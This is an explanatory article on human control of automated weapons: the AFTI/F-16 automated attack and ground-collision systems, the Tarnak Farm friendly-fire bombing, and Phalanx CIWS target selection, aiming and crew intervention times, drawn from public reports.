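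General Dynamics' *AFTI/F-16 Automated Maneuvering Attack System Test Reports/Special Technologies and Outlook* (1986), a collection of papers by the manufacturer's engineers and their government partners, explains why. The United States had large stocks of unguided bombs, but the usual ways of aiming them required a straight final approach that enemy gunners could predict. A hard turn would make the aircraft more difficult to hit, and a computer could fly it more precisely than a person. The goal was to toss bombs from a 4 to 5 g turn as low as 200 feet above the ground.

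Before the attack, the pilot entered the release range and a minimum height. Near the target, the pilot locked an infrared sensor onto it, and a laser measured the distance. Once the pilot engaged the system, the computer calculated a curved path and commanded the bank angle and how hard to turn. The pilot held the button to give consent, and the bomb dropped when the predicted accuracy met a preset standard. The aircraft then turned away and descended to the minimum height, where the pilot took back control. The pilot could override the system or switch it off at any point.

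At 200 feet, a wrong command could kill the pilot before there was time to react. The aircraft had three flight control computers that checked one another, but only one fire control computer, and many of the sensors had no duplicate. The engineers therefore made the fire control computer alternately solve two test problems. The flight control computers checked that the answers were correct and kept changing, since a frozen computer would repeat the same answer. The flight control computers also limited or rejected dangerous steering commands.

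As a last defence, the aircraft could pull itself up. The computer continually estimated how long it could wait before doing so:

*t* = (*H* − *H*ₘ − *L*) ÷ *D*

Here *H* is the height above the ground, *H*ₘ is the minimum height set by the pilot, *L* is the height the aircraft would lose during the recovery and *D* is its rate of descent. At 1,000 feet, with a minimum of 500 feet, a recovery loss of 200 feet and a descent of 100 feet per second, the computer calculates that three seconds remain before the recovery must begin. When the time remaining reached zero, the aircraft rolled towards level and pulled up at 5 g.

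By the interim results of 1986, the aircraft had made 100 test flights in this phase. It had flown complete automatic attacks at 500 feet, but the 200-foot demonstration and the main tests of bombing accuracy were still to come. At first, roughly one attack was aborted for every five that succeeded. After the engineers changed the path so that the aircraft turned around a calculated point above the target, about one was aborted for every fifteen that succeeded. The system could also cope when the target's measured position jumped by 1,500 feet a few seconds before release.

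That flexibility is useful if the new position is correct. If the sensor has locked onto something other than the target, the computer will steer the aircraft there just as accurately, and the pilot has only a few seconds to notice.

The protection against hitting the ground also needed work. In early tests the aircraft sank as much as 350 feet below its minimum height. After the engineers revised the calculation, they flew 61 test runs without another such failure that they attributed to the system. They flew these tests over nearly flat ground because the system relied on a radar altimeter and could not detect a hill ahead. In some diving attacks, the bombing computer planned a release below the minimum height, which conflicted with the ground protection, and the attack was abandoned.

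The pilots liked the automatic turns, which left them free to watch their instruments and look for threats. One paper in the collection describes the pilots as "literally along for the ride" once the attack began, but it also concedes that their workload may only have shifted to other tasks. The infrared sensor often lost the target, so pilots had to keep checking the sensor, and another paper says that problems with it raised their workload to an "intolerable level". These complaints are more credible than the praise because they come from people who were promoting the system.

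Pilots also disliked the "flat turn", in which the aircraft moved sideways without banking. It was unsettling in daylight, and at night the sideways force could convince a pilot that the aircraft was tilting. When pilots consented to the bomb's release during hard turns, the weight of their hand on the release button pushed the control stick with up to six pounds of force. The aircraft treated this as a steering command, which disturbed the flight path needed to deliver the bomb. The pilots temporarily used a different release button, and the engineers later made the stick less sensitive to small forces.

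The project automated the flying and left the search for targets largely to the pilot. General Dynamics and its partners expected the search to keep depending on human perception and interpretation because battlefields vary too much. Testing continued until April 1987 and reached 237 flights, according to *Advanced Fighter Technology Integration (AFTI)/F-16 Automated Maneuvering Attack System Final Flight Test* (Dowden and Bessette, 1987).

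### When the computer takes the controls

The AFTI programme also developed an automatic system with more authority over the pilot than any of the F-16's bombing modes. It was meant to stop pilots from flying into the ground when they were disoriented, distracted or unconscious. The US Air Force had been losing four or five aircraft a year this way since the early 1990s, according to *Ground Collision Avoidance System*, an account of a demonstration flight in a modified F-16D.

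The new version could look ahead by comparing the aircraft's position with a stored terrain map and simulating the F-16 to predict how much room a recovery would need. In 1998 an American and Swedish team tested it in more than 350 manoeuvres over 29 flights, including dives straight at a mountainside. If the pilot did nothing, the computer rolled the aircraft upright at up to 180 degrees per second and pulled up at 5 g. It then returned control to the pilot with the spoken message "You got it!"

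At first, the pilot could override the recovery at any time, as pilots had insisted. The team changed its mind after tests showed that a push in the wrong direction lasting only 0.3 seconds could lose the aircraft hundreds of feet of height. The engineers locked the pilot out of roll and yaw during the recovery, although the pilot could still pull up harder. The pilot could also switch the system off with a paddle on the stick, or by pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force.

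A recovery that starts too early would interfere with pilots who know what they are doing. The testers found that pilots usually pulled up about 1.5 seconds before they would have hit the ground, which left the computer a narrow margin. On the demonstration flight, the test pilot flew through desert hills at about 200 feet without an unwanted recovery. That result is encouraging, but a test pilot flying a prepared route is a limited test of how the system would work in everyday use. The Air Force began fitting a production version to its F-16s in 2014.

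The F-16's collision-avoidance computer takes over if the pilot does nothing while diving at a mountain, whereas no bomb drops if the pilot does nothing during a bombing run. The difference makes sense because the pilot may be unconscious, and because hardly any pilot wants to hit the ground. Avoiding the ground also requires no information about the people below, but a decision to bomb depends on who they are.

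### Tarnak Farm

On the night of 17 April 2002, two American F-16s were returning from a long patrol over Afghanistan when their pilots saw flashes near Kandahar. Canadian soldiers were practising with live ammunition at Tarnak Farm, a former al-Qaeda training site that coalition forces used as a firing range. One of the pilots dropped a 500-pound laser-guided bomb on their position, killing four soldiers and injuring eight. According to the Canadian investigation, the Tarnak Farm Board of Inquiry (2002), the weapons on the range posed no threat to the aircraft at their altitude.

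The pilots were in radio contact with an AWACS, an aircraft that carries a large radar and helps direct other aircraft. The Los Angeles Times (2002) reported that the lead pilot received permission to target the source of the flashes, but not to fire. His wingman then saw more flashes and asked to use his cannon. The AWACS crew told him to hold fire and asked for more information. The wingman provided it, declared that he was acting in self-defence, descended to 10,000 feet and released the bomb. DVIDS's *U.S. Pilots Blamed for Friendly Fire Incident*, a US military news report, gives the same order of events.

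The bomb hit the firing position that the pilot had attacked, so the failure was in the choice of target. Laser guidance can correct a bomb's path as it falls, and a computer can time the release almost perfectly, but neither can tell whether the soldiers below are allies. Greater accuracy made this mistake worse. The F-16's unguided bombs had often missed their targets from medium altitude in 1991, and a miss here might have spared some of the soldiers. (The board also noted that a slightly different point of impact could have caused many more casualties.)

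The pilot also had control in the ordinary sense. He saw the flashes himself, decided what they were, and chose to attack after an instruction to wait. The Tarnak Farm Board of Inquiry traced the sequence to a "failure of perception", in which he mistook an infantry exercise for anti-aircraft fire. It thought expectation had played a significant part. According to PBS (2002), his lawyer said the pilot believed he had followed procedures properly given the information he had.

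Both investigations blamed the two pilots. The U.S. Air Force's *Disciplinary authority for friendly fire incident changed* reports that the joint American and Canadian board found the pilots had failed to exercise appropriate flight discipline. The order to hold fire makes that judgement hard to dispute. But the Canadian board also found serious faults in the information that reached the pilots. Their squadron's planning process had filtered out material about the airspace that might have prevented the attack, and neither they nor the AWACS crew knew that the range existed.

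The wingman had also failed to mark the source of the flashes properly with his aircraft's equipment, so he could not report its coordinates. With those coordinates, the controllers might have realized before he attacked that the supposed enemy fire came from the Canadian exercise.

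## How does the Phalanx gun find, choose and hit a target?

At Tarnak Farm a person chose the wrong target, and the weapon hit it accurately. In automatic mode, Phalanx's computer also chooses the target, based on how a radar contact is moving.

*Normal Modes of Vibration of the Phalanx Gun* (Peterschmidt, 1993) and *Normal Modes of Oscillation of the Vulcan Phalanx Close-In Weapon System* (MacNeil, 1993) give detailed public accounts of the system. Two Navy lieutenants wrote them as companion theses at the Naval Postgraduate School in California while trying to find out why the gun's bullets scattered. They used data from Hughes, which then made the weapon.

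### From first echo to ceasefire

Phalanx's search radar, in the dome at the top of the mounting, scans all round the ship and can detect a target more than 4,500 m away. An echo from that distance returns in 30 millionths of a second, and the radar calculates the range from the delay. It filters out echoes from things that are hardly moving, such as land, and measures the remaining contacts repeatedly to work out their course and speed.

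If a contact passes the computer's tests, the mount turns to face it. The latest version turns at about 115 degrees per second, according to NavWeaps. A quarter turn takes about one second, including the time to speed up and slow down.

A second radar then takes over. It has a narrower view but measures direction much more precisely, and it points the same way as the gun. Naval Gazing puts detection at about 5,500 m, this handover at 4,200 m and the first shots at 1,800 m.

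The distance at which the gun opens fire depends on the target's speed. In Peterschmidt's account, the computer normally waits until the target is about five seconds from a cutoff point 100 m from the ship. For a missile flying at 300 m/s, that means opening fire at 1,600 m. A missile flying at 800 m/s would still be 4,100 m away five seconds before the cutoff, far beyond the gun's effective range of about 2,000 m. The computer instead opens fire when this missile is about 3,450 m away, so that the first bullets meet it at 2,000 m.

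This helps explain why published ranges for the gun disagree. NavWeaps gives a maximum effective range of 1,490 m but also reports that one version engages at 3,600 m. The second figure may be the missile's distance when the gun opens fire, after which the missile keeps flying towards the bullets. The Federation of American Scientists' fact sheet, *MK 15 Phalanx Close-In Weapons System (CIWS)*, lists the range as "Classified".

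The gun fires 50 or 75 bullets per second, depending on the setting. An engagement usually lasts three to five seconds, so the gun uses 225 to 375 bullets at the higher rate. Longer bursts overheat the barrels and wear them out.

The bullets are heavy metal darts with no explosive inside. They can set off the missile's warhead, or damage its body so badly that the air rushing past tears it apart. Peterschmidt reports that it took six hits on average to destroy a missile in experiments at the Navy's Dahlgren test centre.

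The gun stops firing when the target's speed or the strength of its radar echo falls below a threshold. The mount then returns to its resting position and resumes the search. On ships with more than one Phalanx, the mounts exchange information so they don't fire at the same target. The later magazine holds 1,550 rounds, enough for about four five-second bursts.

### The tests a contact must pass

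According to Peterschmidt, a contact counts as an air target if it is on course for the ship or could get onto such a course with a 9 g turn. Its speed must also be between a lower and an upper limit, both of which the crew can adjust within a fixed range.

The direction test stops the gun from shooting down missiles that its own ship has just launched. The minimum target speed is meant to protect friendly helicopters. Phalanx measures direction and distance from its own ship, so it does not defend other ships nearby.

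The allowance for a turn catches missiles that approach indirectly, but it is very generous. An object flying at speed *v* and turning with acceleration *a* follows a circle of radius

*r* = *v*² ÷ *a*

A contact turning at 9 g and 300 m/s has a turning radius *r* of about 1,020 m. If its course makes an angle *φ* with the line to the ship, it can turn directly onto the ship when it is at least 2*r* sin *φ* away. This distance is never more than 2,040 m, so a contact 4,000 m away at that speed could reach the ship from any heading. Taken literally, the turn test rejects nothing at that range, and the computer has to rely on the simpler check that the contact is getting closer.

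The test is stricter for faster objects because they need more room to turn. An object moving at 600 m/s and 4,000 m away passes only if its course is within about 29 degrees of the line to the ship.

The direction test, as Peterschmidt describes it, uses the same 9 g turn figure for every contact, because the computer has not established what the contact is. No airliner could turn that hard, but one flying at 250 m/s and getting closer could still pass the test, leaving only the speed limits to exclude it.

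*Sailors Talk To Phalanx CIWS As It Targets A 737*, an item on the defence news site TWZ, describes a mount following a passing jet, either a Boeing 737 or a Navy patrol aircraft based on it. TWZ saw no real risk, since Phalanx has modes in which it cannot fire without approval. Following an aircraft is also very different from shooting at it, but the incident shows that the mount can turn towards something harmless.

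The speed measurement can also be wrong. The first version's radar measured speed using the Doppler effect, the change in an echo's frequency caused by the target's movement. Helicopter blades move much faster than the helicopter, and Naval Gazing reports that they could make the radar greatly overestimate the helicopter's approach speed. This made the speed limit least reliable for the aircraft it was meant to protect. A new radar in the next version solved the problem.

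### Does Phalanx check for friendly signals?

According to Naval Gazing, Phalanx doesn't use identification friend or foe (IFF), the coded radio replies that friendly aircraft send to identify themselves.

Technical descriptions support the claim, mostly by omission. The National Research Council's *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) describes the US Navy's short-range defences one by one, listing IFF as part of the Sea Sparrow missile system but only a radar for the original Phalanx. The FAS list of sensors for a later version adds an infrared camera but no IFF. Peterschmidt's account is also consistent with the claim, because a gun that could recognize friendly signals would have less need for a speed limit to protect friendly helicopters.

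The claim holds for a Phalanx working alone. Later versions can also work within a ship's combat system, which may combine IFF replies with tracks from several radars. According to FAS, the ship's command system can then control the gun's sensors and modes. A friendly reply could affect whether the gun is allowed to engage, although the gun's own tests would still use only movement.

IFF would not remove the problem entirely. It can confirm that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply does not prove that the aircraft is hostile. Airliners don't carry the military codes, and a damaged friendly aircraft may be unable to reply.

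### Why the gun has to aim ahead

A bullet takes time to reach the target, and the target keeps moving. If **p** is the target's position relative to the gun, **v** its velocity and *s* the bullet's speed, the computer needs the time *t* at which both will be the same distance away in the same direction:

|**p** + **v***t*| = *st*

If a missile 2,000 m away is flying straight at the gun at 300 m/s, and the gun's bullets travel at 1,100 m/s, then the missile and a bullet approach each other at 1,400 m/s. Ignoring drag, they meet after 2,000 ÷ 1,400, or about 1.43 seconds. By then the missile has flown about 430 m, so the bullet hits it about 1,570 m from the gun.

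Even in this simple case, the gun has to aim above the point where the bullet will meet the missile, because gravity pulls the bullet down by ½*gt*², or 10 m, during its flight.

If the same missile is flying at 30 degrees to the line between it and the ship, the bullet takes 1.48 seconds to reach it. In that time the missile moves about 220 m sideways, so the gun has to point nearly 8 degrees ahead of it.

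Drag slows bullets in flight. NavWeaps reports that an explosive shell used by the land-based version of Phalanx takes 3.69 seconds to travel 2,000 m, compared with 1.8 seconds at a constant 1,100 m/s. The narrow, heavy darts fired from ships lose speed more slowly, which is one reason for using them. MacNeil adds that their fast, flat path makes the calculation easier.

The prediction also assumes that the missile will stay on its present course. If the missile starts a turn with sideways acceleration *a* just as the bullet leaves the barrel, it will be about ½*at*² away from the predicted point when the bullet arrives after time *t*. For the missile in the example, a 5 g turn would make the bullet miss by about 50 m. At 500 m, the bullet would arrive much sooner and miss by only about 3 m.

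### Correcting the aim during a burst

Even when the computer's prediction is right, the gun can miss because it is slightly out of line with the radar, the wind pushes the bullets sideways, or a worn barrel fires them a little more slowly than expected. If the barrels point 3 mils too far left, bullets aimed at the missile in the head-on example pass 4.7 m to its left.

A gun that fires on a prediction alone will repeat that error with every bullet. Phalanx uses closed-loop spotting, in which the tracking radar follows both the missile and the outgoing bullets. The computer works out how close the bullets will pass to the missile and in which direction, then moves the gun to reduce that distance to zero. Engineers call this a feedback loop because the result of each correction becomes the input for the next:

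new aim = old aim − measured error

If the bullet stream passes 3 mils to the left of the target, the computer moves the gun 3 mils to the right. A single correction would remove a constant, accurately measured error, but the target moves and the measurements are imperfect, so the gun has to keep correcting throughout the burst.

F-16 pilots correct for a miss in the same way, but only on the next bomb, while Phalanx can correct its aim several times in a few seconds.

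MacNeil emphasizes that the radar measures the bullets before they reach the target. In the 2,000 m example, if the radar could measure the error only when the first bullet passed the missile, another 107 bullets would already be in the air with the same error. If the radar can measure the error after a third of a second, about 25 would be.

Naval Gazing reports an estimate that closed-loop spotting makes the gun about ten times as lethal. A large improvement is plausible, because a constant aiming error can make an entire burst miss, but the estimate comes without supporting trial results.

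### What the correction cannot fix

Closed-loop spotting corrects the average position of the bullets, but individual bullets still scatter around that average. Peterschmidt reports a typical spread of 1.2 to 1.5 mils, meaning that 39 percent of the bullets fall within that distance of the average position.

Some of the scatter comes from vibration. If the tip of a barrel moves about 3 mm, the bullet's direction changes by 2 mils. MacNeil found that a barrel fired on its own has a spread of only about 1 mil, while all six together can reach 2 mils.

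In one of the manufacturer's test firings, the bullets from each of the six barrels formed a separate cluster. The clusters made a ring around the target, and almost no bullets passed through its outline. The fire control system had centred the pattern on the target, so there was no average error left to correct.

The National Research Council says the spread of the bullets is deliberate, to compensate for pointing errors. Some spread does help, because a very tight stream aimed 2 m to one side will miss with every bullet. But the gun evidently had more than was useful, since the Navy wanted an average below 1.2 mils in 1993 and later fitted longer, braced barrels to reduce the spread.

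The effect on the chance of a hit is easy to estimate. If the bullets scatter evenly around a perfectly aimed centre, following the usual bell curve in each direction, the chance that one passes within a distance *R* of the centre is

*P* = 1 − exp(−*R*² ÷ 2*σ*²)

where *σ* is the spread at that range. The table applies this to a missile 20 cm across and a spread of 1.2 mils.

| Range | Spread | Chance that one bullet hits | Bullets needed per hit, on average |
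|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 m | 1.8 m | 0.15% | 650 |
| 1,000 m | 1.2 m | 0.35% | 290 |
| 500 m | 0.6 m | 1.4% | 70 |
| 200 m | 0.24 m | 8.3% | 12 |

Six hits would take about 3,900 bullets at 1,500 m, which is more than two full magazines, but about 72 at 200 m, or one second of firing. Most of a burst's hits therefore come near the end, even if the aim is perfect from the start. A wider missile would be easier to hit, but the chance of a hit would still fall steeply with distance.

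Simulations that Peterschmidt describes agree with this estimate. In one, a missile flying at 600 m/s began a 5 g manoeuvre about 2,000 m from the ship. The gun fired 335 bullets and destroyed it at about 200 m, after only three hits. The manoeuvre worked for so long because the bullets took time to reach the missile. A turn begun as a bullet left the gun would move this missile 34 m from the predicted point at 2,000 m, but only about 0.3 m at 200 m, which is less than the 0.4 m (2 mil) bullet spread the simulation assumed at that distance.

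A kill at that distance may not save the ship from damage, because the wreckage keeps moving. MacNeil modelled a missile that broke into 20 pieces while flying at 1,100 m/s. An average of 1.3 pieces hit the ship when the missile broke up at 1,500 m, and 11 when it broke up at 600 m. Each average comes from only three runs, but the trend is as expected. Naval Gazing reports that the original specification required Phalanx to keep missiles at least 230 yards (210 m) away, a distance presumably meant for slower missiles.

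The National Research Council rates the gun's effectiveness as low inside 500 m, even though the table shows the best chance of a hit there. At short range, according to the Council, the bullets have to detonate the warhead, because a missile that is only damaged may still reach the ship.

The correction also doesn't ensure that the gun is shooting at the right thing. It reduces the distance between the bullets and whatever the tracking radar is following. If that is a friendly aircraft or a cloud of chaff, better correction makes the gun more likely to hit it. In a similar error in 1967, the radar on the USS Halsey Powell followed a tow cable. Phalanx has also fired at the wrong object in service.

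The ceasefire test has the same weakness, because it relies on speed and radar reflection. The computer may fail to distinguish a wreck from a live target if the wreck is still moving fast and reflecting strongly.

### How later versions changed the automation

The Navy has upgraded Phalanx in stages called blocks. The table lists the upgrades that changed what Phalanx does by itself. Its main sources are NavWeaps, Naval Gazing and FAS.

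| Version | Introduced | Main changes to the automation |
|---|---|---|
| Block 0 | 1980 | Engages mainly low-flying targets |
| Block 1 | 1988 | Searches up to the vertical, ranks several threats and matches the length of a burst to the type of target |
| Block 1A | Mid-1990s | Predicts manoeuvring targets better and can work with the ship's other weapons |
| Block 1B | 1999 | Adds an infrared camera and automatic video tracking for boats and slow aircraft |

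Block 1 made the choice of target more complicated. According to NavWeaps, it ranks the first six threats it detects at about 9,100 m. Neither NavWeaps nor Peterschmidt explains how it ranks them, but Peterschmidt writes that the computer calculates each threat's time to impact, which would be a sensible basis.

Block 1A's faster computer made better predictions, so it was worthwhile to fire from further away. Naval Gazing reports an estimate that the new software doubled the gun's maximum range, although the bullets flew no further.

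Block 1B gave the operator a larger role. Phalanx could always fire at boats under manual control, but in 1993 a person still had to point the gun using optical sensors. The infrared camera made it much easier to find a boat, and the video tracker could then follow it. *Last line of defense*, a description by the manufacturer, RTX, emphasizes that operators can now see and identify a target before engaging it.

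A person probably keeps this role because a boat's movement is a poor guide to what it is doing. A fast object flying low towards a warship is probably a missile, but a small boat approaching at 30 knots could be an attacker, a fishing boat or a coastguard patrol.

In this surface mode the gun fires bursts of 50 rounds, with a pause after each to check whether the boat has been destroyed. Meanwhile, the search radar keeps scanning for missiles, and the computer can automatically choose one and switch the gun to it, even when a person is choosing the surface targets.

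### How often does it work?

Public sources give no reliable figure for the chance that Phalanx will stop a missile. In early tests, the prototype on the hulk of the Alfred A. Cunningham destroyed every missile fired at it. According to the National Research Council, Phalanx later engaged Exocet and Harpoon anti-ship missiles successfully in exercises. But neither account gives the number of attempts, which is needed to judge the success rate.

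Naval Gazing reports that Block 1 intercepted 155 mm artillery shells in tests. Shells are hard to hit because they are small, but they follow a predictable path. The Council judged that Phalanx had only limited capability against targets that manoeuvre.

GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2000) describes how the Navy measures a ship's chance of surviving an attack, using a figure called the probability of raid annihilation. A value of 0.9 means a 90 percent chance that none of the missiles in an attack will hit the ship. In 1998 the Navy rated its frigates' capability against existing missiles as low, even though they carried Phalanx. The rating covered all of a frigate's defences, so it does not show how much the gun contributed.

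GAO thought the Navy's ratings were too optimistic. The models behind them assumed perfect weather, perfect crews and equipment that was always available. Phalanx was available only 72 to 81 percent of the time between 1997 and 1999, according to Navy data cited by NavWeaps. In *An Analysis of Critical Material Failures of the Close-in-Weapons-System*, Arca, Carroll and Hughes (2019) found that the systems on US destroyers were available on 86 percent of days in fiscal years 2017 and 2018.

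More recent test results remain largely secret. In 2016 DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, assessed SeaRAM, which uses Phalanx's radar but has a missile launcher instead of the gun. It concluded that there were too few tests, and too few realistic target missiles, to measure how well SeaRAM could protect a destroyer, and it classified further details of the system's performance. DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program*, its fiscal year 2025 report on the combat system that includes Phalanx on many ships, refers readers to a classified document for its assessment of one recent version of that combat system. It found too little data to judge the effectiveness of other versions.

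## What can a ship's crew still decide once Phalanx is switched on?

With Phalanx in automatic mode, the crew can still stop it from firing, but they have only seconds to do so after it picks a target. They make most of their other decisions earlier.

| Decision | When the crew makes it |
|---|---|
| Load the gun and switch it on | Before entering dangerous waters |
| Choose standby, manual or automatic | At any time, ideally before a threat appears |
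| Set the speed limits for a target | Before an engagement |
| Keep friendly aircraft and ships clear | Minutes or hours ahead |
| Turn the ship to give the gun a clear shot | As a threat approaches |
| Command fire, in manual mode | Seconds before impact |
| Stop the gun, in automatic mode | Before it opens fire, or during the burst |

### Settings made in advance

Phalanx fires by itself only if the crew has switched it on, put it in automatic mode, loaded the magazine and fed ammunition to the barrels, according to NavWeaps. It does not fire in standby.

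In manual mode, where the computer can only recommend firing, the system should sound an alarm when its radar is tracking something, according to an official in the Los Angeles Times article *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*. TWZ treats this as a semi-automatic setting and also lists a fully manual one.

Captain Glenn Brindel commanded the USS Stark, a frigate that two Iraqi missiles hit in the Persian Gulf in 1987. In the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, he said he normally kept Phalanx in manual because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. Brindel was defending his own conduct after the deaths of 37 sailors, but his reason was good. The gun cannot distinguish a friendly jet from a hostile one, and he said the rules at the time treated Iraqi aircraft as friendly.

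Raising the lower speed limit protects faster helicopters returning to the ship but also lets slow attackers through. A propeller-driven attack drone may cruise at about 50 m/s, and many helicopters fly faster than that, so no single limit can spare those helicopters and still stop the drone.

NavWeaps describes software and mechanical stops that keep the gun from firing into its own ship's structure. If a missile comes from behind that structure, the captain has to turn the ship to give the gun a clear shot.

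The stops do not protect other ships. A bullet fired at 45 degrees travels about 5,500 m, so a burst that misses can endanger vessels far beyond the target. In 1991, bullets from an American frigate's Phalanx hit a battleship about 5 km away. A captain can reduce this risk by keeping other ships at a distance, or by leaving the gun in manual mode when they must be close.

How much control these settings give depends on what the crew knows about the traffic around the ship. In mid-ocean, with no friendly flights due, almost anything flying fast and low towards a warship is a threat, so a captain who selects automatic there knows fairly well what the gun will shoot at. In a crowded gulf, the same settings could let the gun fire at an airliner or an allied patrol aircraft that the captain doesn't know is there.

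### Who holds the authority

Each gun has its own local control panel, and the ship has a single remote panel for all of them, according to Military Periscope's *20-mm Mk 15 Phalanx CIWS*. Sailors use the local panel, near the gun, to check that the system works. The remote panel is in the combat information centre, where the crew follows the radar picture and directs the ship's weapons. One person at that panel may therefore be supervising several guns.

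The operator usually shares the decision with others in the crew. The formal investigation of the Stark attack, released by the U.S. Navy (2018) after a freedom of information request, shows how one frigate divided the authority. The captain was responsible overall for defending the ship. When he was elsewhere, a tactical action officer ran the defence from the combat information centre. The executive officer, the captain's deputy, had written authority to direct the tactical action officer in an emergency and could take over from him. Below them were a weapons control officer and a fire control technician, who operated both Phalanx and one of the ship's fire control radars.

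The captain also had to follow the regional command's rules of engagement, which gave commanders the right and the duty to defend their ships. The rules also required commanders to radio any unidentified aircraft that might be hostile, first to ask for its identity and intentions and then, if the answer was unsatisfactory, to warn it to turn away. With the numbers filled in, the prescribed warning is about 65 words long and takes 26 seconds to read aloud at 150 words a minute.

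A crew can send that warning to an aircraft 50 km away and wait for a reply, but a missile cannot reply and may reach the ship before the sailor has finished reading the warning.

### The time available

Phalanx starts tracking a target at roughly 8 km and opens fire at roughly 2 km. A missile flying at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, takes about 27 seconds to cover 8 km and 7 seconds to cover 2 km. At 700 m/s, about twice the speed of sound, those times fall to 11 and 3 seconds.

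Published figures for both distances vary. NavWeaps reports that the search radar identifies a target at 10 nautical miles (18.5 km), the second radar locks on at 5 miles and the gun opens fire at about 2 miles. The table compares the round figures with these distances and Naval Gazing's shorter ones, and assumes that all of NavWeaps' miles are nautical. To prevent a shot, the crew has to act after tracking starts and before the gun fires, so they have less time than the missile takes to reach the ship.

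| Figures used | Tracking starts | Gun opens fire | Time to prevent firing (300 m/s / 700 m/s) | First shot to impact (300 m/s / 700 m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round figures | 8 km | 2 km | 20 s / 9 s | 7 s / 3 s |
| NavWeaps | 9.3 km | 3.7 km | 19 s / 8 s | 12 s / 5 s |
| Naval Gazing | 4.2 km | 1.8 km | 8 s / 3 s | 6 s / 3 s |

The round figures give the crew about as much time to prevent firing as NavWeaps's figures do, while Naval Gazing's give them less than half as much. The crew would have more time, about 49 seconds against the slower missile, if they started judging the contact as soon as the search radar found it at 18.5 km. *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, part of a US Navy training manual, also puts the time between first detecting an anti-ship missile and engaging it at less than a minute.

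People can react quickly when the task is simple. Pressing a button when an expected light comes on takes about a quarter of a second, and a driver typically takes about a second and a half to brake for an unexpected obstacle. But the driver can see the obstacle and already knows what to do, while a sailor watching a radar contact has to work out what it is and may have to ask someone else.

The Stark investigation gives a rough idea of how long harder tasks take aboard a ship. After the Iraqi aircraft turned towards the frigate, at least a minute passed before the tactical action officer noticed the turn on radar. A technician took about 45 seconds to go outside and arm the decoy launchers. A lookout saw a bright light on the horizon, at first took it for something on the surface, and reported an incoming missile about two minutes later.

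The Stark's crew did not expect an attack, so these times are probably longer than an alert crew would need. But even if the technician had taken half as long, the job would have used up all 20 seconds between tracking and firing.

### When a stop command helps

If Phalanx, in automatic mode, starts tracking a friendly jet approaching at 250 m/s, the jet takes about 24 seconds to fly from roughly 8 km away to 2 km. That is plenty of time to stop the gun if the operator already knows that a friendly aircraft is due from that direction. If nobody in the room knows whose aircraft it is, they have to find out within those 24 seconds, perhaps by radio. The stop control still works, but the operator has no reason to use it until someone identifies the jet as friendly.

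Once the gun opens fire, the crew has far less time to intervene. The gun fires up to 75 bullets a second, and the first reach a jet 2 km away in about a second and a half. If the operator takes two seconds to react, the gun has already fired up to 150 bullets, and the first have hit or passed the aircraft.

Navy gunnery training teaches several ways to stop firing. FAS's *Gunnery Officer* explains that "cease fire" stops the guns and drops the current firing solution, although tracking continues. "Check fire" keeps the solution so the crew can resume firing quickly. Anyone who sees a danger can call "silence", which orders everyone to freeze.

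Orders for the crew to freeze were written for guns that people fire. Such an order will stop a gun that needs a sailor to keep firing it, but a gun in automatic mode will keep firing until someone uses the manual override. The person who spots the mistake may be a lookout outside, who must then tell the operator at the panel.

Watts argued in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a 2023 submission to a British parliamentary inquiry, that air defence operators have sometimes struggled to exercise deliberate control because the systems are fast, complex and demanding to supervise. The times above support the point about speed. They also suggest that a faster way to stop the gun would help only a little, because the crew spends most of the time recognising the mistake.

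### What manual mode costs

Manual mode makes it much harder for Phalanx to fire by mistake, but it also delays the response to a real threat. Kunstmann describes close-in weapons as built to respond faster than people can, but a short delay may do less harm than this suggests.

The estimate below gives the average number of hits on a missile flying at 300 m/s before it comes within 200 m of the ship. It assumes the gun fires at its higher rate, with the same bullet spread and missile width as in the earlier table of hit chances.

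| Operator's delay | Missile's distance when firing starts | Average hits before 200 m |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,600 m | 4.6 |
| 2 seconds | 1,000 m | 4.0 |
| 4 seconds | 400 m | 1.9 |
| 5 seconds | 100 m | 0 |

If the operator responds within two seconds, the gun loses only about one hit in eight, because most hits come late in the burst. A four-second delay loses more than half. The estimate ignores drag and assumes the aim is perfect from the first bullet. In practice the gun needs part of the burst to correct its aim, so a delay probably loses more hits than the table shows. The gun has no hits to spare, because a kill takes about six.

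Manual mode can therefore work against a single, fairly slow missile if someone is already watching the panel and ready to fire. It is much riskier when the operator is doing another job, or when several missiles arrive together and each needs its own command, and that is when the argument for automatic mode is strongest.

### Boats and slow aircraft

Operators use the Block 1B version's infrared camera mainly against boats and slow aircraft, by day or night. A person has time to identify these targets.

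A boat approaching at 30 knots (about 15 m/s) takes nearly three minutes to travel from 4,000 m to 1,500 m. In that time the crew could read out a 26-second warning, wait to see whether the boat turns, and read it again. A drone flying at 50 m/s would cover the same distance in 50 seconds, which gives the crew time to look at it carefully but probably not to discuss it at length.

The picture can show that a contact is a boat with people aboard, but not what they intend to do. A fishing crew that hasn't heard the radio warning may keep coming, just as an attacker would. The operator still has to make a difficult judgement, but has minutes to make it and can use information the radar doesn't provide.

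The camera can also help the radar track a missile, which may improve the aim but does not give the operator more time to decide.

### C-RAM, the version on land

The US Army uses a version of Phalanx called C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar) to protect bases from rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs. It sits on a flatbed trailer with its own generator and control station. According to NavWeaps, the first units went to Iraq in the summer of 2005 to defend bases and other important sites around Baghdad, and C-RAM also protected British forces near Basra. By 2008 the region had more than 30 units, and a spokesman for Raytheon, the manufacturer, credited them with defeating 105 attacks. Judging how well they worked would also require knowing how many attacks they failed to stop.

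A mortar bomb gives the operators about as much time as a subsonic missile. Ignoring air resistance, a bomb fired at 45 degrees that lands at a distance *R* stays in the air for

*t* = √(2*R* ÷ *g*)

A bomb 4 km away is about 29 seconds from impact. If the radar takes five seconds to establish the bomb's path, and the gun opens fire ten seconds before impact, when the bomb is about 1.7 km away, the operators have about 14 seconds to confirm the target.

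They can also identify their targets more easily than a ship's crew can. A mortar bomb flies in a steep, predictable arc that no ordinary aircraft would follow, so its path is good evidence of what it is.

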